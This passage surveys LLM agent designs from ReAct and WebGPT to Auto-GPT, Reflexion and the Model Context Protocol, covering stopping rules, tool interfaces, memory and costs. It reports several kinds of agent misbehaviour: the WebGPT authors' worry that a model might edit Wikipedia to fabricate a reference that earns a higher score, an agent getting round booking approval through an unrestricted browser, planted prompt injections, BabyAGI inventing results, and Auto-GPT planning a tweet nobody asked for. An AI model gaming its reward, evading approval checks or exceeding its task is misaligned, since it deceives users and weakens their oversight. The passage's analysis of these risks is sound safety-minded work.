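Yao and colleagues saw an early sign that training models to reason and act would work better than prompting them. When they prompted two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct gave the worst results of the four methods they compared on HotpotQA, because the models struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. The researchers then trained these models further on 3,000 trajectories that ReAct had produced and that ended in correct answers, and ReAct became the best of the four. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the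 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Later developers trained agents by reinforcement learning on whole tasks.

This weakens the critique when applied to current agents, because a model that needs no worked examples can't depend on how closely they match the task. Its performance could still depend on how closely the task resembles its training. Longer reasoning also takes more time and computation, and models sometimes overthink a simple step or ignore a fact in their context.

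### What stops the loop

The formula for the loop has no stopping condition, so the scaffold needs a stopping rule. The usual one is a finish action, such as the command that submits an answer in HotpotQA. Many current scaffolds treat any reply without a tool call as the finish. In WebShop, buying something ends the task. All of these rules rely on the model to judge correctly that it is done. Given the same request for banana chips under $50, the acting-only agent clicked on the first result, a hundred-pack in the wrong flavour for $85, and bought it, which ended the task.

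A model stuck in a loop may never stop on its own, as users of Auto-GPT found. Bhambri and colleagues saw the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeat invalid actions until it ran out of steps. A step limit ensures that the run ends whatever the model writes. Yao and colleagues set the limit at seven steps for HotpotQA and five for Fever, after finding that more steps didn't help. Only about 1% of the trajectories with correct answers were that long.

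Limits this tight only suit short tasks, and the point at which the agent stops matters. If the hotel agent stops after four actions, it is on the payment page and the user has no room. If it stops after five, it has paid but may not be able to tell the user. When the task is to answer a question, the scaffold can discard the attempt and try another method, as in the combination that scored 35.1 on HotpotQA, but it can't do that once the agent has paid for a room.

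A budget caps tokens, money or time instead of steps. This matters because the model normally has to take in the whole context again at every step. If the prompt has P tokens and each step adds k more, then over n steps the model reads

nP + k × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 500 more per step, ten steps come to 42,500 tokens, while a hundred steps come to about 2.7 million. In the ALFWorld experiments, Bhambri and colleagues used roughly 14 million tokens of input to get 150,000 tokens of output over 134 games.

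Finally, a person can stop the agent, refuse to approve an action, or correct the agent and let it continue. In the ALFWorld game, editing two thoughts took much less work than typing dozens of actions. But the person has to be watching at the right moment and check the action as well as the thought, since the agent that wrote about a pack of six clicked on something else.

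## How text becomes action

What an agent can change depends on its interface, meaning the outputs that its scaffold accepts as actions and what the scaffold does with each one. The ReAct agent that answered questions from Wikipedia had only three commands, and anything else it wrote had no effect outside its own context. The early projects built quite different interfaces around fairly similar language models.

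### WebGPT's text browser

In December 2021, ten months before ReAct, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web, as described in *WebGPT*. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model received each page as plain text and output one of a few commands.

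| Command | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link, with the link's number | Opens that page |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| Scrolled up or down, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the last one |
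| End: Answer | Stops browsing and moves on to writing the answer |
| End: Nonsense, Controversial | Stops without answering |

If the model wrote anything else, the software ignored it but still counted it towards the maximum number of actions.

ReAct keeps adding to one long context, but WebGPT started with a fresh one at every step. After each command, the software wrote a new prompt containing the question, the visible part of the page and a summary of past actions. This kept the prompt from growing with every page, but the model lost anything it had read that wasn't in the summary. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations.

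GPT-3 needed training to use this browser because it hadn't learned the commands. Nakano and colleagues paid contractors to answer questions in a graphical version of the browser. Each question took about 15 minutes. The researchers collected around 6,000 of these demonstrations and trained the model to imitate them.

Imitation alone was unlikely to take the model far beyond the contractors. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of answers with their references and asked which was better, collecting about 21,500 comparisons. They used some 16,000 of these to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. If one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is

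1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

so a lead of one point means about 73%.

The researchers used the reward model in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward. The second was best-of-n, in which the model answered the same question up to 64 times and the reward model picked the highest-scoring answer. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was 58%. Combining the two methods added little, so the final version used imitation training and best-of-64.

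People preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, with ties counted as half, and to the forum's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. The first comparison is the better test, as Nakano and colleagues argue, because both sides followed the same instructions and supplied references. But the raters judged only whether the references supported an answer and did no research of their own, which rewards a model for picking convincing references over representative ones. On a separate test of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true. One false answer was that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

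Best-of-64 suits browsing, where the 63 discarded attempts leave nothing behind, but not booking hotels.

WebGPT had live access to the web during training as well as afterwards. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Even if no demonstrator had done this, they expected reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour if the model happened to try it, presumably because a better reference would earn a higher score. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low, since it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it was far from capable of getting around that limit. For more capable models, they wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before granting web access, even in training, and suggested "tripwire" tests to detect early on whether a model was exploiting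 its access.

### SayCan's robot skills

A robot can receive a well-formed command that it can't carry out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks for help. A language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, but the kitchen may not have one, or the robot may not be able to operate it. The paper's system, SayCan, controlled a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen.

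SayCan's robot had a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up, each with a short description. The software used a language model, PaLM-540B, to calculate the probability of each description as the next line of a plan. This calculation used the same token probabilities as ordinary text generation, but the model couldn't produce an invalid command because the software scored only the listed descriptions.

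Let i be the instruction, s the current state and ℓ the description of a skill. SayCan gives the skill the score

p(ℓ | i, steps so far) × p(success | s, ℓ)

and the robot carries out the skill with the highest score. The first factor is the language model's estimate that this skill is the right next step. The second is the estimated chance that the robot would succeed at it from where it is now. That estimate comes from reinforcement learning in which a skill earned 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average reward to expect equals the probability of success.

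Suppose the robot hears about the spilled drink while no sponge is in view. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Skill | Right next step | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Find a coke can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Using the language model's score alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge it can't see. The product of the two scores is highest for "find a sponge", so the software adds that to the plan and scores every skill again. With the sponge now in front of the robot, picking it up might have the highest score, at 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. This continues until the highest-scoring option is "done".

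SayCan's success estimate works much like a precondition in STRIPS, but it comes from the robot's training instead of a programmer. SayCan chooses one step at a time. It has nothing like STRIPS's add and delete lists, so it can't predict how a skill will change the world.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, counting an attempt as successful if two of three judges agreed that it was. In a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and carried out 60%. Planning accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the drop in completed instructions came from the robot's movements. When the researchers added skills for drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

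Without the success estimates, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as putting a can on the counter from different starting points. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, compared with two when it used the language model's probabilities alone. The sample is small, but the method was meant to help with this kind of instruction.

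The language model caused 65% of the errors, and the success estimates caused the rest. On long instructions, the model mostly failed by stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also mishandled negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Having the model write a short explanation before the scoring fixed this in several examples.

SayCan also had limited feedback, because it estimated each skill's chance of success before running it but had no separate check afterwards. If the robot dropped the sponge, the plan would still list "pick up the sponge" as a finished step. Ahn and colleagues point to follow-up work that added such feedback in words.

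### Calling a tool

A language model can take many useful actions, such as doing arithmetic or querying a database, without a browser or a robot arm. It only has to choose a program that can do the task and write the right input for it.

In *MRKL Systems* (2022), Karpas, Abend and colleagues at the Israeli company AI21 Labs proposed a design called MRKL, pronounced "miracle". A neural network called a router sends each request to one of several expert modules, such as a language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a company's database. If none of them fits, the request goes to a general language model.

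A language model can add long numbers more reliably when it has a calculator. In published results, GPT-3 working alone added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 80% of three-digit sums, 26% of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums right. Jurassic-X, which pairs a language model with a calculator, was trained only on single-digit numbers but got every addition right up to nine digits. The calculator did the adding, and the model had to pass it the two numbers and the operation.

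All of Jurassic-X's errors therefore came from passing the wrong input to the tool, and such errors could be frequent. After training on numbers written as digits, it got only 16% of arithmetic problems right when the numbers were spelled out. In the same way, a booking service can work perfectly and still reserve a room for the wrong night if the model gives it the wrong date.

MRKL's designers trained the router separately for each module. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to learn for itself when a tool would help. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system.

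They started with a handful of written examples for each tool. Prompted with these, GPT-J went through a large collection of web text and inserted calls wherever it found one likely. The software executed all of these calls and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Let x₁ to xₙ be the tokens of the text, i the position of the call, and z some extra text placed in front. The prediction loss is

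L(z) = − Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed from j = i to n

A lower loss means a better prediction. The weights w shrink with distance from the call and reach zero after five tokens, so a call has to help almost immediately. The researchers compared two losses:

L⁺ = L(the call and its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(the call without its result)

Schick and colleagues kept a call only if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool. Including the call without its result matters because the wording of a question can give the model a hint, and the result has to add something beyond that hint. They list examples with their scores.

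| Text | Call and result | L⁻ − L⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| The Nile has an approximate length of [call] 6,853 kilometers | Question answering: 6,853 km | 2.08 |
| Catch this fast train to success! [call] Don't wait weeks | Wikipedia search: a hit single called "Fast Train" | 0.92 |
| A Portuguese heading about the best schools in Jersey [call], followed by English text | Translation: The Best Schools in Jersey | 0.70 |
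| 85 patients (23%) were hospitalised. Of them, [call] 65% had a cardiac aetiology | Calculator: 85 / 23 = 3.70 | −0.02 |

With natural logarithms, the Nile's score means the next few tokens became about eight times as probable on average. The rule also rejects the pointless division. But it measures prediction, not usefulness, so the irrelevant song scores higher than the correct translation, and no threshold would keep the translation and drop the song.

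The researchers then trained GPT-J on the text containing the surviving calls. When the finished model, Toolformer, writes a marker showing where a result should go, the software pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, compared with 14.8% when the researchers disabled its calls and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times as large. Searching Wikipedia helped less. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Toolformer scored 48.8%, below the 65.9% GPT-3 scored from memory, partly because Toolformer couldn't rephrase a query that had returned nothing useful.

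To make Toolformer use tools more often in the tests, the software started a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if the model would normally have written something else. Toolformer still fell well short of the agent loop, because the software allowed only one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly. The training examples also contained no chains of calls, so the model never learned to pass one tool's output to another.

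The training method also suits only tools that look things up or calculate. The software has to execute every candidate call before it can evaluate it, which is harmless with a calculator but would be risky with a payment service. The method also favors calls that make the next five words easier to predict, and sending an email may not do that even when it is exactly what a user wants.

A model that can read instructions doesn't need separate training for each tool. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's launch announcement from March 2023, describes how outside companies could connect their services to the chatbot. A company supplied a specification of its service and a short file with a name and description. One sample description reads "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The software put the documentation for the user's chosen plugins into the model's context, and the model used it to write calls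 to those services. The first plugins came from companies such as Expedia, OpenTable and Instacart.

A plugin's description is partly ordinary prose, which is much easier to write than the Internet Softbot's logical models, but nothing guarantees that the language model will interpret it correctly.

OpenAI restricted the two tools it ran itself. The browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI said this reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. The code interpreter ran Python in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with no internet access. Testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or misuse information the model passed to them.

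Users seem to have preferred these two restricted tools to the plugins that could order groceries. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said that plugins hadn't yet found a market. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day, but he hadn't made a habit of using any outside plugin. He liked another writer's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on the service's website.

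The same month, OpenAI made tool calls available to programmers in general. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a developer describes a function and the model replies with the inputs for it in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The model would turn "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" into a call to send_email with a recipient and a message. OpenAI had trained the models to recognise when a call was needed and to follow the format. The developer's software then decides whether to run the call, and OpenAI advised asking the user before sending an email, posting online or buying something. As with Jurassic-X, the inputs can still be wrong, so a correctly formatted call can send the email to the wrong person.

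### ACT-1 and the buttons on the page

Tool calls work only for services that someone has connected. Adept, an American start-up, wanted a model that could use software as people do. It announced its first model in September 2022, before Toolformer and the plugins existed. According to Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), the model worked through a Chrome extension. It observed a simplified version of the visible part of a page and could click, type and scroll using the page's buttons, fields and other elements. Adept had designed the simplified version to work across websites.

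ACT-1's actions were much like those in World of Bits, five years earlier. In Adept's videos, a user typed a request in ordinary language and the model carried it out over many steps. One sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. Other videos showed the model working in a spreadsheet, using several programs together, looking up information it lacked, and avoiding a mistake that a person had corrected once.

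The videos were good evidence that such an agent could work at least sometimes, but they didn't show how often. Adept chose the examples and sped up the recordings, and its announcement included no success rate, list of test tasks or comparison with another system. Adept left the details of the model and software for "an upcoming technical post". WebGPT and SayCan were published with enough information for other researchers to see how often they failed and why, whereas ACT-1's announcement mostly showed what Adept hoped to build. Adept expected that within a few years, most interaction with computers would take place in natural language.

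Adept didn't stay independent long enough to do this itself. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with other team members, and licensed Adept's technology.

### Tool calls and screen control today

Current agents act through structured tool calls, screen control, or both. Each tool call needs a connection to the service behind it, and at first developers built these connections one at a time. Connecting each of ten applications to fifty services this way could require 500 separate pieces of software.

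Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to replace separate connectors between each AI application and each service with a common standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that whoever runs a service builds a server for it, and whoever makes an AI application builds a client that can connect to any such server. Ten applications and fifty services then need 60 pieces of software. According to Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the server gives the model a list of tools, along with documents and ready-made prompts, and the model can then send requests to the server.

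A request is short. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), shows one that calls a tool named "search" with the input "otters". Since the July 2026 version of the standard, every request contains all the information the server needs, so any copy of the server can respond. If a task takes several calls, such as making a booking, the server can issue a reference that the model passes back with each later call.

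OpenAI had predicted in its plugins announcement that open standards would emerge, and it later supported the one developed by its competitor Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). By then there were 10,000 active servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol, as Model Context Protocol (2025) reported. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits at over 400 million a month. These are downloads by developers and their automated systems, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people use the protocol.

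An agent that controls a screen typically receives a picture of the screen and writes an action such as "click at 640, 412" or "type Lisbon", which the scaffold carries out as if a person had used the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's Operator worked this way. Such an agent needs no server, so it can in principle use any program that a person can, including old office software and websites whose owners never thought about agents.

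But a click by itself carries very little information. If the hotel agent books through a tool, its call might contain the hotel's name, the price and the words "free cancellation". The scaffold can compare the price with the user's limit of €150, or hold every call to the booking tool until the user approves it. If the agent books by clicking, the scaffold receives only two coordinates. The same click might scroll a list, choose the Cedro's non-refundable rate or pay for the room, depending on what is on the screen. A safeguard therefore has to interpret the screen too, and it can misread a page just as the agent can.

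Screen control also tends to give an agent more access than its task requires. A hotel's server can offer an agent a tool for searching but not one for paying. An agent in the user's own browser has whatever access the user has there, which may include email, saved cards and a bank account. Developers can limit this by giving the agent a separate browser without the user's accounts, but the agent then has to ask the user to log in or pay.

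Structured calls aren't automatically safer, however. If a tool can run any command on a computer, a correctly formatted call to it can do almost anything, from listing files to deleting them. The scaffold has to examine the command itself, which may be a long program. For this reason, it made sense for OpenAI to keep the code interpreter in a sandbox. Connecting to a server also puts text written by its owner into the model's context, and that text could contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted for the agent to follow.

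The two routes can overlap. One of the first servers Anthropic released was for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. An agent with this server can click the buttons on a page through tool calls. If a developer requires approval for the hotel's booking tool but leaves the browser unrestricted, the agent can still use the browser to book a room without approval.

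## Auto-GPT and BabyAGI: breaking a goal into tasks and remembering the results

A model that can call tools still needs a way to choose its next task. In the spring of 2023, two open-source programs gave OpenAI's models goals as large as running a business and had the models break them into tasks. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a company called Significant Gravitas in Edinburgh, wrote Auto-GPT. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. Both put existing models in a loop with new prompts, and neither trained a model, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* points out.

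Accounts from the time usually date Auto-GPT to 30 March and BabyAGI to 2 April. Kahn (2023), for instance, writes in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Richards uploaded his program on 30 March. But according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, he created the repository on 16 March, and one of its earlier names was Entrepreneur-GPT. On 30 March he posted a demonstration on Twitter, reproduced in Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, and announced that users could now give the program any task they liked. Ecosyste.ms dates BabyAGI to 00:40 UTC on 3 April, when it was still 2 April in Seattle. Nakajima had shared a longer version on Twitter on 28 March.

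### BabyAGI's task list

Nakajima told Kahn that he had seen people use ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder", asking it for business plans and marketing material, and thought GPT-4 might be able to run the whole company. He decided only after posting a prototype that it would work better as an agent for tasks in general. A friend came up with the name BabyAGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Nakajima didn't claim to have built.

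His first release had fewer than 150 lines of code. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* rebuilds the program with LangChain, a toolkit for linking prompts together, and shows every part. In each cycle, the program calls the same language model three times, each with a different prompt.

```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]

repeat until the cycle limit:
    task    = remove the first item from tasks
    earlier = names of up to five stored tasks whose
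              results best match the objective
    result  = model, asked to do the task
              (sees objective, earlier, task)
    store task and result
    new     = model, asked to create more tasks
              (sees objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks   = model, asked to reorder the list
              (sees objective, tasks + new)
```

The guide includes a run with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". These are its first two cycles.

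| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Make a to-do list | Gather data on the expected temperature range |
| Result | Four steps, from checking the temperature range to publishing the report | A forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit |
| New tasks | 5 | 5 |
| Open tasks afterwards | 5 | 9 |
| Next in line | Gather data on the expected temperature range | Check the current weather conditions |

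The model made up the forecast, because the program had no connection to a weather service. Nakajima's original didn't carry out its answers either, according to Kahn, and LangChain describes BabyAGI as a program that can "pretend to execute tasks". In the third cycle the model wrote that it had checked the weather again and gave a range of 60 to 70 degrees. This contradicted its earlier forecast, which was missing from the prompt because the prompt listed only the names of finished tasks and not their results.

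The run ended there, without a weather report, because the guide had set a limit of three cycles. Nothing in the program checks whether it has reached the objective. It removes one task per cycle, and the reordering prompt tells the model not to remove any others. If the list starts with L₀ tasks and the model adds m per cycle, then after n cycles its length is

Lₙ = L₀ + n(m − 1)

If the list started with one task and each cycle completed one and added five, it would have 201 tasks after 50 cycles. The list can run out only if the model adds fewer than one task per cycle on average.

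STRIPS also broke goals into subgoals, but it added a subgoal only when an action in the plan had an unmet precondition, so every subgoal served a purpose. BabyAGI has no such test. By the end of the second cycle, its list included researching historical weather patterns and comparing the forecast with the historical average, though a report on today's weather required neither.

Connecting tools at least partly fixes the invented forecasts, but it doesn't shorten the task list. Other developers, including LangChain's own team, soon released versions of BabyAGI that could search the web.

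### Auto-GPT's prompt and reply

Auto-GPT doesn't keep a separate list of tasks. At every step the model receives one long prompt and replies with a plan and a single command, much as a ReAct agent writes a thought and then an action. A programmer with the username stevenic analyzed this prompt, ran it through GPT-4 by hand, and described the results on OpenAI's forum in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*.

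The prompt starts with a name and role for the model, here Story-GPT, an AI that writes stories. It then instructs the model to make its decisions independently, "without seeking user assistance". The goals come next. A user could set up to five, as Gizmodo's *Yo dawg, I heard you like AI…* explains, but stevenic set only one, to write a short story about flowers. The prompt also states that the model's short-term memory holds about 4,000 words, so it should save anything important to a file.

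Next the prompt lists 20 commands. The model can search Google, ask a question about a web page, write or delete files, run a Python program, generate an image, send a tweet, do nothing, or declare the task complete. It can also start other agents and send them messages. After the commands come a reminder that every command has a cost and an instruction to the model to criticise its own behaviour constantly. The last instruction is to reply in JSON, the structured format that OpenAI later used for function calls. GPT-4's first reply contained the following.

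| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The user presumably wants an original and engaging story |
| Plan | Research the meanings of flowers, choose an idea, write and edit the story, generate a cover image, send both to the user in a tweet |
| Criticism | Avoid plagiarism, clichés and anything too complicated |
| Command | Search Google for "types of flowers and their meanings" |

The user had asked for neither a picture nor a tweet.

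By default, Auto-GPT asks for approval before running a command. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces the message, which lets the user authorise this command, authorise the next N commands at once, exit, or type feedback. Someone who wanted a story for private use could therefore still stop the tweet before it was posted.

In continuous mode, Auto-GPT runs its commands without asking, either for a set number of steps or indefinitely. Latent Space warned in April 2023 that this was "very likely to go wrong" and that users had to monitor it closely. If users have to watch every step, the mode saves them little more than pressing a key to approve each one. The model also had no command for asking the user a question, so it had to guess when a goal was unclear. The main new command in stevenic's simpler replacement for Auto-GPT was "ask".

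### Loops and unfinished work

Both projects attracted a lot of attention. By 12 April, Auto-GPT had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, where users star projects they like or want to follow. Kahn describes videos of people using the new agents to find sales leads, research products, prepare for podcasts, and write and debug software. One user set up a version called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. People chose which runs to post, as Adept did with its videos of ACT-1.

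Many other users got much less out of them. Xiao, who worked at the software company Jina AI, cites reports that Auto-GPT frequently got stuck in a loop, sometimes for a whole night. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that the general-purpose agents of the time could do little beyond making lists. Some people had got BabyAGI to simplify and test code, but only with a lot of guidance. These reports are anecdotes too, and nobody counted the failures. But Auto-GPT's developers also acknowledged problems. In *Auto-GPT v0.3.0*, their notes for a release in early May, they wrote that most of the remaining issues concerned the memory system and the way the program generated prompts.

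In the flower story, stevenic traced several problems to the scaffold. It put each of the model's replies into the next prompt twice, once from its memory and once from the conversation history. When the model started a second agent to think of story ideas, the new agent didn't receive the list of flower meanings the first had just looked up. Later, to find the highest-rated of eight story ideas, the model wrote a program and submitted it with the "evaluate code" command, which only asked a model to guess what the program would do. Most of these extra calls were unnecessary, stevenic argued, because the model could have made the same decisions itself. Removing the calls between agents cut the total roughly in half.

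Xiao thought the agents looped because the list of commands was too short for many tasks and because GPT-4 wasn't good enough at dividing a problem into parts the commands could handle. That is plausible, but a user whose agent had looped all night couldn't easily tell which cause was responsible.

### What a task cost

Each step required a call to GPT-4, for which OpenAI then charged $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Xiao assumed that every step filled the model's 8,000-token context window, the most text it can take into account at one time, with 80% prompt and 20% output.

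| | Tokens | Price per 1,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6,400 | $0.03 | $0.192 |
| Output | 1,600 | $0.06 | $0.096 |
| One step | 8,000 | | $0.288 |
| Fifty steps | 400,000 | | $14.40 |

This rough estimate is probably high. Early steps have shorter prompts, Auto-GPT could hand simple work to the cheaper GPT-3.5, and Xiao gave no data for his claim that small tasks commonly took 50 steps. But the estimate covers only a single run that ends. Oren Etzioni, who had built the Internet Softbot three decades earlier, told Kahn that he considered large accidental charges the most immediate risk of the new agents. He could also easily imagine situations in which the agents would be hard to control.

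Xiao's more interesting objection was that Auto-GPT had no way to save a successful series of actions as a function and run it again with a different input. If it spends $14.40 working out how to find a good Christmas recipe and the user then wants one for Thanksgiving, it has to work everything out again for another $14.40, even though only the name of the holiday has changed. Xiao compared this to playing Minecraft and having to build everything from scratch at the start of each session.

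### Retrieval by similarity

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI both saved text from earlier steps. An agent that works for hours produces far more text than fits in the context window, so the scaffold has to store most of it elsewhere and choose what to put back. In a tweet that helped make Auto-GPT famous, Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers behind World of Bits, compared one call to GPT to one instruction on a computer. He wrote that a program built from such calls would have to "page data in and out of context window".

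The usual method relied on embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in LangChain's guide, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The scaffold saves an embedding with every memory. To find memories that bear on a query, it embeds the query as well and compares the lists, for example by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

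Here q is the query's list and m the memory's. The scaffold adds the memories with the highest similarity to the prompt.

Both projects could use a vector database, software built to run such searches over very large collections. Xiao thought this was overkill because, at 29 cents a step, hardly anyone would run an agent long enough to collect more than a few thousand memories. An ordinary program could compare a query with 10,000 memories in less than a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds.

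Faster search wouldn't have helped much, because choosing the right memories is the harder problem. BabyAGI used the overall objective as its query in every cycle, whatever the current task was. Even a well-chosen query can bring back the wrong memory. The hotel agent might save the note "The Aurora has a room for €128" and, a few minutes later, "The Aurora's last room has gone". Both closely resemble the question of whether the Aurora has a room, and similarity alone can't show that the second note replaces the first.

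### Recency, importance and relevance

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Generative Agents*. They used a version of GPT-3.5 to control 25 characters in a small simulated town, where the characters went to work, talked to one another and remembered what had happened. Each character had a memory stream, a list of everything it had observed, in order. To decide what to put in a prompt, the software gave every memory a score:

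score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by a fixed percentage for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory. The language model rates the event's importance from 1 to 10 when the character first records it. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the present situation. The software rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1, then adds them.

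To use invented numbers, this rule might give the hotel agent's older note 0.1 for recency, 0.3 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 1.3. The newer note might get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, a total of 2.3, and rank higher even though its wording matches the question less closely. A weakness of the rule is that retrieving a memory makes it count as recent again, so an outdated note that the agent keeps consulting stays near the top.

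The characters also drew conclusions from their memories, a process Park and colleagues called reflection. When the total importance rating of recent events passed a set threshold, the software prompted the model for questions those events raised, retrieved memories relevant to the questions, and saved the model's answers as new memories. A character could then use a general conclusion, such as that a neighbour is devoted to his research, without retrieving every memory of him talking about it.

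To test the design, the researchers interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. On a rating scale like those used for chess players, the full version scored 29.9, the version without reflection 26.9, and the version without memory, planning or reflection 21.2. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character scored 23.0.

The researchers also gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end of two simulated days, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it. Isabella had invited 12 of them, and five turned up. Three said they were busy, and the other four had expressed interest but never made plans to go.

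The rankings measured whether characters seemed believable, not whether they could get things done. A guest who says she would love to come and then forgets is believable, but an assistant that agreed to book a hotel and then forgot would be useless. The method also cost thousands of dollars for two simulated days.

### Learning from failure in words

Auto-GPT's prompt asked for self-criticism at every step, including the first, when the model had done nothing yet to criticise. It answered with general advice about clichés, and stevenic doubted that the field was needed. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the model criticise itself after a failed attempt, when it could look back over the whole trajectory. The model wrote down what had gone wrong and what to do differently, and the scaffold added this note to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. If M is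 the set of notes so far, the policy π(aₜ | cₜ) becomes

π(aₜ | cₜ, M)

The model's parameters don't change. M usually holds only the last one to three notes, so that they fit in the context window.

In one of the ALFWorld household games, the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent looked for the mug first and failed. It then wrote a note that it should have looked for the lamp first, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there next time. On its second attempt, it did so and completed the game.

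The scaffold must also detect when an attempt has failed. For ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues had the scaffold stop the agent and prompt it to write a note if it repeated an action more than three times and got the same response, or took more than 30 actions in all. This simple rule would have caught many of Auto-GPT's loops.

Within 12 rounds of attempts, an agent combining ReAct with Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 games. ReAct without the notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished 22 percentage points lower. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 with Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

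But a note can mislead the agent if the judgement that prompted it was wrong. For the programming problems, the model wrote its own tests to find out whether its code worked. On a different set of problems, called MBPP, these tests passed faulty code much more often, and GPT-4 did slightly worse with Reflexion (77%) than without it (80%). On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving. Its notes didn't help it think of better search terms.

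Like WebGPT's best-of-64 method, Reflexion suits tasks in which a failed attempt does no lasting harm, such as those in ALFWorld, which returns the mug to its starting place before each new attempt.

### Voyager's saved programs

A note from Reflexion helps with one task, but the model still has to choose every action again. Voyager, an agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues described in *Voyager* in May 2023, saves the actions themselves. It plays Minecraft, which Xiao had used for his comparison a month earlier.

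Voyager uses GPT-4 to propose a task that suits the character's inventory and location, such as making a stone pickaxe. GPT-4 then writes a short JavaScript program to do it, and Voyager runs the program in the game. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives the error messages and a report of what happened, and revises the code, up to four times. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the character has completed the task. If so, Voyager saves the program in a library along with an embedding of its description. For later tasks, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best, and the new program can call them, so a program for mining iron can reuse the one for making the pickaxe.

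This is very close to what Xiao had asked for. Voyager has to develop a method only once, and can then run it again with little effort or use it as part of another method.

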